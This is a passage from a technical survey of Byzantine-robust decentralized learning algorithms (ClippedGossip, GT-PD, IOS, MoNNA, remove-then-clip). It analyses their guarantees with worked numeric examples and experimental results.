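Suppose a peer holds the model (1, 1) and has two honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour. It gives weight 1/4 to itself and to each neighbour, and its clipping radius is 2.5.

| Neighbour | Model | Difference | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| B (honest) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) | 5 | (1.5, 2) |
| Z (Byzantine) | (−59, 81) | (−60, 80) | 100 | (−1.5, 2) |

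The clipped differences add up to (1, 4). The peer adds a quarter of this, (0.25, 1), to its model and gets (1.25, 2). The ideal result is (2, 2), which the peer would reach by averaging with A and B and keeping Z's weight for itself. The clipped result is 0.75 away from this ideal. Plain averaging with all three neighbours gives (−13, 22), which is 25 away.

The error arises because clipping removes half of B's honest pull and Z still adds a pull of its own. A larger radius preserves more of B's pull but also allows a larger pull from Z.

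| Radius | New model | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| 1 | (1.25, 1.4) | 0.96 |
| 2.5 | (1.25, 2) | 0.75 |
| 5 | (1.25, 3) | 1.25 |
| 10 | (0.5, 4) | 2.5 |
| No clipping | (−13, 22) | 25 |

### The radius in the proof, and the one a peer can compute

He and colleagues choose the radius by balancing these two errors. Let Sᵢ be the weighted sum of squared distances to the honest neighbours:

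Sᵢ = Σ over honest j of wᵢⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²

An honest difference of length a loses a − τ when it is longer than the radius, and a − τ is never more than a²/τ. Clipping the honest neighbours therefore costs at most Sᵢ/τ. The Byzantine neighbours add at most δᵢτ. The two bounds are equal when

τᵢ = √(Sᵢ/δᵢ)

and each is then √(δᵢSᵢ). In the example, Sᵢ is (1 + 25)/4 = 6.5 and δᵢ is 1/4, so the radius is 5.1 and the error is at most 2.55 whatever Z sends. (The theorems use expected squared distances in place of the actual ones.)

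This radius must shrink, as it does, when the honest models come together, because a fixed radius would let D shift their average indefinitely. If every peer on the line of four used a fixed radius of 5 and took no gradient steps, D could always send a value far above C's, and the average of A, B and C would rise by 5/9 in every round.

Sᵢ contains only honest neighbours, so a peer applying the rule would have to know which neighbours are honest, which the threat model rules out. It would also have to know the variance of their noise. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) therefore calls the rule an oracle. Gaucher and colleagues, who raise the same objection, designed CS₊, a clipping threshold that a peer can compute. A later section covers it.

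He and colleagues offer a practical substitute. The peer ranks the models by distance from its own and selects the nearest ones up to a total weight of 1 − δₘₐₓ, where δₘₐₓ is the largest Byzantine weight around any honest peer. The radius is then

τᵢ = √(Σ over selected j of wᵢⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²)

In the example, if the peer counts its own weight, it selects itself, A and B and gets a radius of 2.55, which happens to be close to the best value in the table. This is half the radius in the proof because the formula does not divide by δᵢ. He et al. describe the adaptive radius as generally a bit smaller than the theoretical one, but if the peer selected exactly the honest models, the adaptive radius would be less than a third of the theoretical radius at a Byzantine weight of 10%.

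"Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip" does not prove convergence for the adaptive radius, and attackers can influence that radius. Suppose Z returns a copy of the peer's own model. The copy has distance zero, so the peer selects itself, Z and A, and the radius falls to 0.5. The new model is then (1.2, 1.1), which is much closer to where the peer started than to (2, 2). The same attack can exclude honest neighbours from UBAR's average entirely, whereas ClippedGossip keeps them in but reduces their pull. If the peer's own weight and the copies' weight together reach 1 − δₘₐₓ, the radius can drop to zero, and the peer then trains alone.

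He and colleagues tested five fixed radii from 0.1 to 10, as well as the adaptive rule, on ten honest and two Byzantine peers under three attacks. Accuracy was similar for all the fixed radii, and the adaptive radius did well throughout. However, Wu and colleagues saw a fixed radius fail under sign-flipping.

### The training loop and local momentum

In training, peer i keeps a running average mᵢ of its own gradients, called local momentum. In each round, it does the following:

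1. Compute the gradient gᵢ on a random batch and update the momentum: mᵢ (new) = (1 − α) mᵢ + α gᵢ.
2. Take a local step with the new momentum: yᵢ = xᵢ − η mᵢ.
3. Send yᵢ to the neighbours and receive their models.
4. Apply ClippedGossip: xᵢ (new) = yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · CLIP(yⱼ − yᵢ, τᵢ).

Momentum averages out much of the batch noise, as it does in the server setting. With α = 0.1, the noise variance in mᵢ settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single gradient, or about 5%. Honest models then lie closer together after their local steps, so a smaller radius can be used without clipping them, which reduces the attackers' influence. Momentum does not remove the differences between honest models that are caused by their data.

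In the proof, α is 3ηL, where L bounds how fast the gradients can change as the model changes. A smaller step size η therefore gives a longer memory of past gradients, and the noise contributes nothing to the final error. When there are no attackers, the bound that He and colleagues prove on the number of rounds is slightly better than the best earlier one for decentralized SGD if the noise is large and the target error is small.

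### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems require that the honest subgraph is connected, that the weights at each honest peer sum to one, and that two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. In this section, γ is the spectral gap of the honest subgraph, which He and colleagues define as 1 minus the factor by which a round of honest averaging shrinks disagreement.

One theorem concerns a single exchange without gradient steps. Let V be the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average. With the radius from the proof, the new models' mean squared distance from the old average is at most

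(1 − γ + c√δₘₐₓ)² · V

and the squared shift of the average itself is at most c²δₘₐₓV. Without Byzantine peers, this is the usual rate of gossip averaging. If the honest peers already agree, V is zero and no attack can separate them. In a complete graph γ is 1, and the method has the same kind of guarantee as a robust rule at a server.

The exchange is guaranteed to help only if c√δₘₐₓ is less than the spectral gap γ. In the proof, c = √32, so the Byzantine weight δₘₐₓ must be below γ²/32. Halving the spectral gap therefore cuts the permitted Byzantine weight to a quarter.

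He and colleagues suggest that honest peers can lower δₘₐₓ by giving more weight to themselves. This does not help if every peer does it. If all peers halve the weights of their links, both δₘₐₓ and γ halve, so the ratio δₘₐₓ/γ² doubles. Only selective changes could lower the ratio, for instance at a few peers with many suspicious neighbours.

Unlike the theorems for BRIDGE, the training theorem covers heterogeneous data and random batches. It also covers non-convex losses. If δₘₐₓ is at most a small constant times γ², the squared gradient of the honest objective at the average honest model, averaged over all rounds, approaches at most

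constant · δₘₐₓ ζ²/γ²

where ζ² measures heterogeneity, averaged over the honest peers. The bound is zero when there are no Byzantine peers or when the data are i.i.d. The peers also reach consensus: after T rounds, with a step size suited to T, their mean squared disagreement is of order ζ²/(γ²T).

The theorem also shows that honest peers gain from working together, which the theorems for BALANCE do not. To bring the rest of the error below ε, the peers need a number of rounds whose leading term is proportional to

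(σ²/ε²) · (1/N + δₘₐₓ/γ²)

for N honest peers with batch noise σ². When the Byzantine weight is very small, twice as many honest peers need half as many rounds.

### How much Byzantine weight the proof allows

The constants in the proofs allow very few attackers. In their discussion, He and colleagues call the method provably robust with a spectral gap of 0.35 and 10% attackers, but the constants in their appendix allow a Byzantine weight of only 0.38% for a single exchange at that gap. For training, the proof needs δₘₐₓ to be at most γ²/10,240, which is 0.0012% at the same gap. Even in a complete graph, the limit would be about 0.01%, or one Byzantine peer among 10,000. He and colleagues note that tighter inequalities would improve the constants and that the method tolerates far more attackers in practice.

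The constant in front of δₘₐₓζ²/γ² is 32,000. For quadratic losses like those on the line of four, peers that train alone finish with an average squared gradient of exactly ζ². The bound is lower than ζ² only when δₘₐₓ is below γ²/32,000. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error grows with Byzantine weight and poor connectivity, but it is of little use for deciding whether a particular network is safe.

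Loose constants explain only part of the strictness. A connected honest subgraph is a much weaker requirement than BRIDGE's reduced-graph condition, and the two triangles joined by three links meet it. Suppose one triangle holds 0, the other holds 10, and the Byzantine peer Z is linked to all six peers. Every link has weight 1/5, and every peer uses the same radius. Z sends each peer the mirror image of the model that peer receives from the other triangle, so a peer at 0 gets −10 and a peer at 10 gets 20. The two pulls on each peer cancel at any radius, so the triangles stay at 0 and 10. Z's weight is 20%, far above the 0.5% limit for one exchange given this network's spectral gap of 0.4.

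To test the theory, He and colleagues ran ClippedGossip without gradient steps on four honest peers in a line, two holding 0 and two holding 200. Each of the two middle peers also had a Byzantine neighbour. They varied the link weights and found that the final error depended on δₘₐₓ/γ² much more clearly than on either quantity alone. The median and the trimmed mean did not bring the peers closer together. ClippedGossip used the oracle radius here, which they could compute because they knew which peers were honest.

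### Why some error remains

In each round, the local steps push honest models apart by a distance of order ηζ, and averaging removes a fraction γ of the disagreement, so it settles at about ηζ/γ. The clipping radius must be large enough to let differences of that size through, which allows attackers to shift the average model by about √δₘₐₓ · ηζ/γ per round. An honest gradient step moves it by η times the length of the gradient. Progress can stop when these two movements balance, which happens when the squared length of the gradient is about δₘₐₓζ²/γ². The step size cancels, as in Wu and colleagues' bound, so smaller steps do not reduce this value.

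A better rule could reduce this error but not eliminate it in every network. He and colleagues prove this for the simpler task of agreeing on the average of numbers that are each 0 or 1. Two equally large groups of honest peers, A and B, have a single link between them, and one Byzantine peer has a link to each group. Everyone in A holds 0. Now compare two cases:

- Everyone in B holds 0, and the Byzantine peer imitates a group like B in which everyone holds 1. The correct average is 0.
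- Everyone in B holds 1, and the Byzantine peer imitates a group in which everyone holds 0. The correct average is ½.

In both cases, Group A sees one outside group with zeros and one with ones, so its answer is wrong by at least ¼ in one of them. The groups can be arbitrarily large, so the attacker's share of all links can be close to zero. The attacker's power comes from its position next to the only honest link between the groups.

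### The dumbbell experiment

Networks like this one cause trouble even without an attacker. He and colleagues built a dumbbell-shaped network from two groups of ten honest peers, which they compare to two continents joined by an undersea cable. Each peer was linked to every other peer in its group, and a single link joined the two groups. The peers trained a neural network on handwritten digits. Group A had only the digits 0 to 4 and group B only 5 to 9, so each group needed the connecting link to learn the other group's digits.

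After 900 rounds, group A's averaged model reached only about 50% accuracy with the trimmed mean, the geometric median or MOZI (the original name of UBAR). A model that recognises only the group's own five digits would get the same accuracy. ClippedGossip matched plain gossip averaging. When both groups had all ten digits, every rule did well.

The peer at A's end of the link receives nine models from its own group and one from B. The model from B is far from the other nine because B's data are different, so a rule that selects models by their agreement discards it, as does MOZI's loss test. ClippedGossip keeps the model's weight in the average and at most scales down its difference from the peer's own model.

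He and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was bucketing, in which a peer sorts the models it holds into random pairs, averages each pair and passes the averages to its aggregation rule. The model from B is then usually averaged with one from A, and the result is closer to the other models. The second was to add a second, random link between the groups, which raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286.

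| Rule | Bucketing | One more link | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | above 50%, below ClippedGossip | about 50% | above 50% |
| Geometric median | one point higher | about 50% | above 50% |
| MOZI | almost unchanged | about 50% | above 50% |
| ClippedGossip | slightly better | faster | above 50% |

Adding links alone did not help the rules that discard outliers, because those rules also discarded the models received over the new links. He et al. recommend adding random links together with ClippedGossip, which can use them.

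Groups in a network can each reach good accuracy without reaching consensus with each other. In a CIFAR-10 test on a dumbbell network with i.i.d. data, the averaged model of each group was more than 80% accurate under the geometric median and the trimmed mean. The average of all 20 models was less than 30% accurate because the two groups had found very different solutions. Under ClippedGossip, the overall average was at least as accurate as the group averages.

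Because these tests had no attackers, they measure how much a defence harms training, not how well it protects. ClippedGossip becomes plain averaging when the radius is large, so it was unlikely to do worse than the other methods unless the radius was too small. He and colleagues also ran each setting only once. A more informative test used a smaller dumbbell with ten honest and two Byzantine peers, neither of them next to the link between the two groups. When the data were heterogeneous, the trimmed mean and the geometric median again ignored the link, and only ClippedGossip brought the two groups' models together.

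ClippedGossip also does not need an honest majority around every peer. He and colleagues placed five honest peers in a ring and attached eleven Byzantine ones, so that one honest peer had three Byzantine neighbours and two honest ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median always failed, while ClippedGossip withstood the attacks. However, the data were i.i.d., so training alone would probably have worked too, and with a clipping radius of only 0.1 the peers were close to doing that.

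### Adding gradient tracking and random link dropout

What remains of ClippedGossip's error comes from heterogeneity, and without attackers there is a well-known way to deal with that. In gradient tracking, each peer keeps a second vector hᵢ, the tracker, which estimates the average gradient of all peers. Peers exchange trackers along with their models:

xᵢ (new) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ − η hᵢ

hᵢ (new) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ + gᵢ (new) − gᵢ

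Each peer's tracker starts at that peer's own gradient. If the weights are doubly stochastic, the average of the trackers always equals the average of the latest gradients, and mixing brings the individual trackers towards that average. On the line of four, the best shared model is 15, where the local gradients are 15, 9, −3 and −21. These add up to zero, so trackers that agree are all zero and the peers stay at 15, although none of them is at its own optimum.

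Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026) add two defences to gradient tracking in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, and call the result GT-PD. One defence is ClippedGossip's clipping step, which they call self-centered projection. Each peer clips its neighbours' models around its own model and their trackers around its own tracker, and all peers use the same fixed radius τ.

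With a common radius, exchanges between honest peers leave the average of their models unchanged. If one honest peer clips its neighbour's difference to d, the neighbour clips the opposite difference to −d, and the two movements cancel because the weights are equal. When radii differ between peers, as in ClippedGossip's proof, the average can change. For example, two honest peers at 0 and 10 with link weight ½ and radii 1 and 3 move to 0.5 and 8.5, so their average falls from 5 to 4.5 with no attacker present.

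The other defence is to switch off links at random, with suspicious links off more often. Both ends of a link use a shared random seed, so they drop it in the same rounds, and each adds the lost weight to its own. The mixing matrix therefore stays doubly stochastic, which is not generally true when each peer decides alone which neighbours to discard. How suspicious a link is depends on the squared distance between the two models divided by the average of their squared lengths, plus the same ratio for the trackers. (A small constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) Each ratio lies between 0 and 4. If the total s is at most a tolerance s₀, the peers keep the link. Otherwise they keep it with probability

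exp(−λ(s − s₀))

The experiments used s₀ = 3 and λ = 1. A neighbour that reverses the sign of the peer's model but copies its tracker scores almost 4, and the peers keep the link in about 37% of rounds. If it reverses the signs of both, it scores almost 8, and they keep the link in less than 1% of rounds.

Gradient tracking also lets errors accumulate. Each update adds the latest change in the gradient to the old tracker, so an error in the average tracker never fades. With a Byzantine weight of 1/5 at every honest peer and a radius of 1.5, the error can be 0.3 per round, which can add up to 30 after 100 rounds. The variant GT-PD-L therefore multiplies the mixed trackers and the old gradient by 1 − β in every round. This leak limits the total error to (1 − β)/β times the error of one round, or 2.7 for β = 0.1. It also discards some honest information, which brings back a small error from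 heterogeneity.

### What GT-PD's theorems require

The theorems for both variants assume smooth local losses, a strongly convex average loss and a connected honest subgraph. The strong convexity assumption excludes neural networks, but ClippedGossip's theorem covers them.

If peers drop every link to a Byzantine peer, GT-PD converges at a linear rate until only an error from batch noise remains. That error shrinks with the step size, and heterogeneity does not add to it. Dezhboro and colleagues call this case an idealised benchmark, because their dropout rule never reduces the probability of keeping a link to zero.

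When some Byzantine links are still active, the theorem for GT-PD-L requires honest messages to pass unclipped. Dezhboro and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability if the clipping radius is large enough and the Byzantine weight stays within a limit. That limit shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows, which they attribute to the method of proof. One could calculate the radius from properties of the problem and a bound on the Byzantine weight, without knowing which neighbours are honest.

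The remaining error in the squared distance from the best model includes the term

36 (δₘₐₓτ)²/(η²c²)

where c measures how strongly the average loss curves upwards. As with BALANCE, smaller steps make this part of the guarantee worse. With a Byzantine weight of 1/5 and the settings of the experiments (τ = 1.5, η = 0.05, c = 0.01), the term alone is about 13 million. The experiments also exceeded the theorem's limits on step size and Byzantine weight, so their results are evidence about the algorithm but do not test the theorem.

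### The MNIST results

Dezhboro and colleagues trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits on 20 peers with four neighbours each. Four peers were Byzantine, and the data were heterogeneous. The attackers reversed the sign of the honest average and scaled it up before sending it, or used one of two subtler attacks. "A little is enough" (ALIE) hides a small shift within the normal spread of honest values, and inner product manipulation (IPM) pushes against the direction of the true gradient.

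| Attack | GT-PD | GT-PD-L | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversed | 86.5% | 86.9% | 82.6% |
| ALIE | 5.9% | 88.3% | 84.0% |
| IPM | 84.2% | 86.7% | 84.6% |

The leak made the difference under ALIE. Without it, small errors built up in the trackers until accuracy fell below the level of guessing.

The evidence for random dropout is weaker. Under the sign-reversing attack, GT-PD-L kept links to Byzantine peers in 2.6% of rounds, but it kept links between honest peers in only 13%. Under ALIE it kept 33% of the Byzantine links and 21% of the honest ones, so dropout favoured the attackers. Dezhboro and colleagues credit the good result under ALIE entirely to clipping and the leak. They attribute the low honest figures to batch noise, which makes honest peers' trackers differ, and derive a rule for choosing a higher tolerance, but they did not use it in the experiments. They compared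 GT-PD only with the trimmed mean and undefended gradient tracking. The experiments did not include ClippedGossip, or GT-PD-L with dropout switched off, so it is unclear how much tracking or dropout improves on clipping alone.

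## What is gained by removing outliers first, or by removing and then clipping?

The clipping radius in ClippedGossip's proof depends on the distances to a peer's honest neighbours, but the peer cannot tell which neighbours are honest. Removing the farthest models avoids this problem. If a peer drops at least as many neighbours as are Byzantine, starting with those farthest from its own model, any Byzantine model it keeps is no farther away than some honest model it dropped. The distances to honest models therefore limit how far the remaining models can move the peer's own, and the peer needs only an estimate of how many of its neighbours, or how much of their weight, may be Byzantine.

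### IOS: discarding the model farthest from the average

Wu and colleagues designed iterative outlier scissor (IOS) to meet the two conditions from their analysis, a small contraction constant and a doubly stochastic virtual mixing matrix. The peers first build a symmetric, doubly stochastic mixing matrix for the whole network, for example with the Metropolis-Hastings rule. In each round, peer i takes a gradient step, exchanges models with its neighbours, and then does the following, where qᵢ is its estimate of the number of its Byzantine neighbours:

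1. Compute the weighted average of the models it still holds, including its own, with the weights rescaled to sum to one.
2. Discard the model farthest from this average, but never its own.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until it has discarded qᵢ models.
4. Use the weighted average of the remaining models, again with rescaled weights, as its new model.

One extreme model can drag the average so far that honest models on the other side look like outliers. Recomputing the average after each removal corrects this.

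The theorem for IOS requires qᵢ to be at least the true number of Byzantine neighbours. It also limits Wᵢ, the sum of the qᵢ largest weights that peer i gives to its neighbours, which is the most weight it could discard:

Wᵢ < 1/3

To see where the third comes from, let μ be the Byzantine share of the weight still in the average, D the distance between the average honest model and the average Byzantine model, and r the distance from the average honest model to the farthest honest one. The overall average is μD away from the honest average, so every honest model is within r + μD of the overall average, while at least one Byzantine model is at least (1 − μ)D away from it. If (1 − 2μ)D is greater than r, the peer always discards a Byzantine model. Otherwise it may discard an honest one, but the Byzantine average is then within r/(1 − 2μ) of the honest average, which limits the harm.

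This argument works only if μ is below one half. In the worst case, the peer discards only honest models, with a total weight of up to Wᵢ, and keeps Byzantine models with a total weight of Wᵢ. The Byzantine share of the remaining weight is then Wᵢ/(1 − Wᵢ), which is below one half exactly when Wᵢ is below one third.

In a complete network with equal weights, the condition requires the assumed number of Byzantine peers to be less than a third of all peers. On a ring with Metropolis-Hastings weights, every neighbour has a weight of exactly 1/3, so the theorem does not cover even one Byzantine neighbour.

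When the condition holds, the contraction constant is at most

ρ ≤ 12Wᵢ / (1 − 3Wᵢ)

for the peer with the largest Wᵢ. This bound is loose. At Wᵢ = 1/4 it is 12, and it falls below 1 only when Wᵢ is below 1/15.

To guarantee consensus, ρ must be below ρ* = λ/(8√N), the limit from the general analysis. For IOS this becomes

Wᵢ < ρ* / (12 + 3ρ*)

In a complete network with equal weights, this condition requires more than 9,200 honest peers to tolerate even one Byzantine peer. Wu and colleagues show that in random networks the number of Byzantine peers allowed grows in proportion to √N. IOS nevertheless worked well in their tests with 20 honest and up to six Byzantine peers.

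### Where the discarded weight goes

The theorem compares IOS's output with a virtual average in which each honest peer adds its Byzantine neighbours' weight to the weight it gives itself. For example, suppose honest peers A and B give each other a weight of 1/4, and A also gives 1/4 to a Byzantine neighbour, while B has none. If A adds that neighbour's weight to its own, A and B still give each other 1/4. The honest peers' weight matrix stays symmetric and each of its rows sums to one, so each column does too.

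If A instead split the lost quarter among all its remaining models in proportion to their weights, B's weight at A would rise to 1/3, while A's weight at B would stay at 1/4. The matrix would no longer be symmetric, and its columns would generally not sum to one.

IOS does share out the weight in this way when it rescales. Even if a peer discards exactly its Byzantine neighbours, the result differs from the virtual average by the Byzantine weight times the distance between the result and the peer's own model. The theorem includes this difference in ρ rather than in the mixing error. The averaging that peers carry out is generally not doubly stochastic, although the virtual mixing matrix is.

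### MoNNA: averaging the nearest models

In nearest-neighbour averaging, a peer drops the models farthest from its own and gives equal weight to the rest. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) combines this rule with local momentum in an algorithm called MoNNA. The algorithm needs a fully connected network, in which every peer exchanges models with every other. The paper leaves sparse networks to future work.

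MoNNA also allows for messages that take arbitrarily long to arrive. If up to f of the n peers are Byzantine, a peer cannot wait for all n − 1 other models, because the Byzantine peers may never send theirs. Each honest peer therefore proceeds as follows:

1. Update its momentum with a new gradient and take a local step.
2. Broadcast the resulting model and wait until n − f − 1 models from other peers have arrived.
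3. Drop the f models farthest from its own.
4. Average the remaining n − 2f models, including its own, with equal weights.

Peers may repeat steps 2 to 4 several times before they compute the next gradient. With 16 peers and f = 3, each peer averages ten models. It ignores three that arrive late and drops three more, and all six could come from honest peers.

Peers exchange models using signed echo broadcast, a standard protocol that stops a Byzantine peer from sending different models to different peers. The sender first collects signed confirmations of its model from more than (n + f)/2 peers, then sends the model with these signatures. Any two groups of that size have an honest peer in common, and an honest peer signs only one version, so two versions cannot both get enough signatures. The protocol prevents behavior that the standard threat model allows, but it requires extra messages.

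This helps the proof because any two honest peers each choose n − 2f models from the same n, so at most 2f of one peer's choices are missing from the other's. The models they share are identical and cancel when one peer's average is subtracted from the other's, so only the remaining choices can make the averages differ.

### What the theorems for MoNNA guarantee

Farhadkhani and colleagues describe mixing with two numbers, α and λ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the condition for IOS.) Let V be the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average. After mixing, this spread is at most αV, and the squared shift of the average is at most λV. If n is at least 11f, a single exchange achieves

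α = 9.88f/(n − f) and λ = 9f/(n − f)

At n = 11f, α is 0.988, so the proof guarantees that each exchange reduces the spread by only 1.2%.

The training theorem covers non-convex losses, random batches and heterogeneous data. After T rounds, the expected squared gradient of the honest objective, averaged over the rounds, is of order

√((σ²/T) · (1 + f)/n) + (f/n)ζ²

This holds for every honest peer's own model, whereas ClippedGossip's theorem concerns the average of the honest models. The second term does not vanish, and no algorithm can improve on its order, because Byzantine peers can pose as honest ones with unusual data.

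The first term implies that honest peers need about 1 + f times as many gradients to reach a given accuracy as they would without attackers. If one peer in eleven is Byzantine, (1 + f)/n never falls below 1/11, so enlarging the network does little to reduce the noise.

Without momentum, the bound would contain another lasting error of order (f/n)σ². Momentum complicates the proof because differences between the peers' models increase the differences between their momentum vectors, which drive the models further apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a small enough step size limits both differences.

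MoNNA can also tolerate fewer than n/5 Byzantine peers if the number of exchanges per gradient grows in proportion to log n. The lasting error is then of order (f²/n)ζ², and the gradient overhead grows with (1 + f)². With ten Byzantine peers among 60, f²/n is 1.67, compared with 0.17 for f/n.

The constants are again large. At n = 11f, the factor in front of ζ² in the full theorem is about 33 million. Peers with quadratic losses reach a factor of 1 if each trains alone, and the theorem's factor falls below 1 only when fewer than about one peer in 8,600 is Byzantine.

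In experiments, MoNNA tolerated far more than this. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, three of them Byzantine, and had the Byzantine messages always arrive first. MoNNA nearly matched training without attackers under all four attacks. ClippedGossip did about as well when the Byzantine peers trained on wrong labels, but its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, under two of the other attacks. BRIDGE stayed at around 10% under all four.

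These results do not isolate the effect of nearest-neighbour averaging, since BRIDGE ran without momentum and ClippedGossip used a lower momentum coefficient than MoNNA (0.9 instead of 0.99). The theorems also do not cover these tests, because the peers exchanged models only once per gradient although more than one in eleven was Byzantine.

### Remove-then-clip: filtering before clipping

Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, returned to sparse networks with a symmetric, doubly stochastic mixing matrix. (This is a different Yang from the one who worked on ByRDiE and BRIDGE.) Each peer needs δₘₐₓ, an upper bound on the Byzantine weight around any honest peer. After a local step with momentum and an exchange of models, peer i does the following:

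1. Remove the received models one by one, starting with the farthest from its own, for as long as the total weight removed stays within δₘₐₓ.
2. Compute a clipping radius from the survivors: τᵢ = √((1/δₘₐₓ) · Σ over survivors of wᵢⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²).
3. Clip the survivors around its own model and average: xᵢ (new) = xᵢ + Σ over survivors of wᵢⱼ · CLIP(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ).

The peer adds the weight of each removed model to its own model, a step that is only hypothetical in IOS's virtual average. The radius has the same form as the one in ClippedGossip's proof, with the remaining neighbours in place of the unknown honest ones. It equals the practical radius that He and colleagues suggested for ClippedGossip, divided by √δₘₐₓ. The formula uses expected squared distances, so in practice a peer has to substitute the distances it observes.

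Yang and Ghaderi prove that the squared distance between the output and the virtual average is at most

10 δₘₐₓ · (largest squared distance from peer i's model to an honest neighbour's)

The bound given for ClippedGossip with its unknowable radius is 4δᵢ times the weighted sum of these squared distances, which is usually smaller. If δₘₐₓ is 10% or more, the bound for remove-then-clip is no better than what a peer gets by ignoring its neighbours, because the virtual average is never farther from the peer's own model than the most distant honest neighbour's model is.

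In training, the average squared gradient approaches a level of order δₘₐₓζ²/γ² if δₘₐₓ is at most of order γ², where γ is the spectral gap of the honest subgraph. ClippedGossip has a guarantee of the same order, although ζ² here bounds the largest difference between a peer's gradient and the mean rather than the average difference. The theorem covers non-convex losses and heterogeneous data, but it does not state the constants, so one cannot use it to calculate how much Byzantine weight a given network may contain.

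### How much does the clipping add?

For a fixed set of models, removal alone has a smaller worst-case error than this bound. Let M be the largest distance between peer i's model and an honest neighbour's model, and suppose δₘₐₓ is correct. The surviving Byzantine models lie within M of peer i's model and have a total weight of at most δₘₐₓ, so they move the output by at most δₘₐₓM. The honest models that the peer removed by mistake also have a total weight of at most δₘₐₓ, so losing them moves the output by at most another δₘₐₓM. The total error is therefore at most 2δₘₐₓM, and the squared error is at most 4δₘₐₓ²M², which is always below 10δₘₐₓM². Clipping may still help against particular attacks, but the guarantee holds without it.

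In many cases clipping has no effect. The peer shortens a survivor only if δₘₐₓ times that survivor's squared distance exceeds the weighted sum of all the survivors' squared distances. If all links have equal weight and δₘₐₓ is the weight of one link, this cannot happen, because the sum includes the survivor's own term.

In the main experiment, 30 peers learned to classify handwritten digits over random networks with a link probability of 1/2. Yang and Ghaderi sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the peers, so the data were very heterogeneous. Byzantine peers used the IPM, ALIE or "dissensus" attack. Dissensus pushes each peer away from its honest neighbours. The table gives remove-then-clip's lead, in percentage points, over ClippedGossip before the slash and over the geometric median after it.

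| Model | Byzantine peers | IPM | ALIE | Dissensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 5 | 10 / 14 | 6 / 3 | 9 / 6 |
| Neural network | 5 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 7 | 13 / 14 |
| Neural network | 10 | 26 / 22 | 4 / 7 | 35 / 26 |

UBAR did worst throughout. With the linear classifier, remove-then-clip came fairly close to an ideal version of averaging that knew which peers were Byzantine.

The comparison did not include IOS or removal without clipping, so it is unclear how much clipping contributed. It probably contributed little with five attackers. If the busiest peer had 20 neighbours, each link would have a weight of 1/21. At the δₘₐₓ of 0.2 used in that test, a peer with 14 neighbours would then remove four of their models. It would clip the farthest of the other ten only if that model's squared distance was more than 2.4 times the average for the ten.

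Yang and Ghaderi object to the amount of computation IOS requires, because it measures the distances again after every removal. A peer with 100 neighbours that discards 30 of them computes 2,565 distances under IOS and 100 under remove-then-clip.

### The three rules on one set of models

Suppose seven peers form a complete network with equal weights, and two of them are Byzantine. One honest peer holds 10 after its local step. The other honest peers hold 9, 8, 4 and 3, and the Byzantine peers send 13 and 37. Each rule's parameter is set correctly for two Byzantine peers, with q = 2 for IOS, f = 2 for MoNNA and δₘₐₓ = 2/7 for remove-then-clip. In MoNNA, the peer holding 10 waits for only four models, which here are 9 and 4 from honest peers and 13 and 37 from the Byzantine peers.

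| Received model | IOS | MoNNA | Remove-then-clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 8 (honest) | keeps | arrives too late | keeps |
| 4 (honest) | keeps | drops | shortens, so that it counts as 5 |
| 3 (honest) | keeps | arrives too late | drops |
| 13 (Byzantine) | drops second | keeps | keeps |
| 37 (Byzantine) | drops first | drops | drops |
| New model | 6.8 | 10.67 | 9.29 |

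The mean of the honest models is 6.8, the virtual average, which returns the Byzantine weight to the peer, is 7.71, and plain averaging gives 12. IOS first removes 37, the model farthest from the initial average of 12. The average of the remaining models is 7.83, and 13 is slightly farther from it than 3 is. Under remove-then-clip, the peer measures distances from 10, so it drops the honest 3 and keeps 13. The squared distances of the remaining models are 1, 4, 36 and 9, which sum to 50 and give a clipping radius of 5.

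MoNNA's result ranges from 9 to 10.67, depending on which honest models arrive in time. If the peer waited for all six models and dropped the two farthest from its own, it would get 8.8.

IOS does best in this example because the peer's own model is at the upper end of the honest range, which makes the average a better guide to what is normal. The advantage disappears if both attackers send 15. IOS then drops the honest 3 and 4, because the two Byzantine models pull the average towards 15, and returns 11.4. Remove-then-clip drops the same two models and returns 11 without clipping anything. MoNNA returns between 9 and 13.33. All of these moves are bounded, but most take the peer away from the other honest models.

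### What happens when the estimate is wrong

Now suppose both Byzantine peers send 1,000, and the receiving peer assumes it has one, two or three Byzantine neighbours. As before, the Byzantine messages arrive first in MoNNA.

| Assumed number | IOS | MoNNA | Remove-then-clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 172 | 205–206 | 149 |
| 2 (correct) | 6.8 | 5.7–9 | 7.8 |
| 3 (too high) | 7.75 | 10 | 9.0 |

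If the estimated number of attackers is too low by one, every rule lets an arbitrarily large value through. Remove-then-clip computes its clipping radius from the surviving values, so the radius grows with the remaining attacker's distance. Doubling that distance roughly doubles the attacker's pull, which a fixed radius would have limited.

In MoNNA, a low estimate of f can also stop training. A peer with f set to 1 waits for five models, but only four arrive if both Byzantine peers send nothing.

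Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a small δₘₐₓ and raising it until training reaches the desired accuracy. This could work for faults that show up early. But an attacker could behave well until the peers have settled on a small value. Poor accuracy may also have other causes when the data is heterogeneous.

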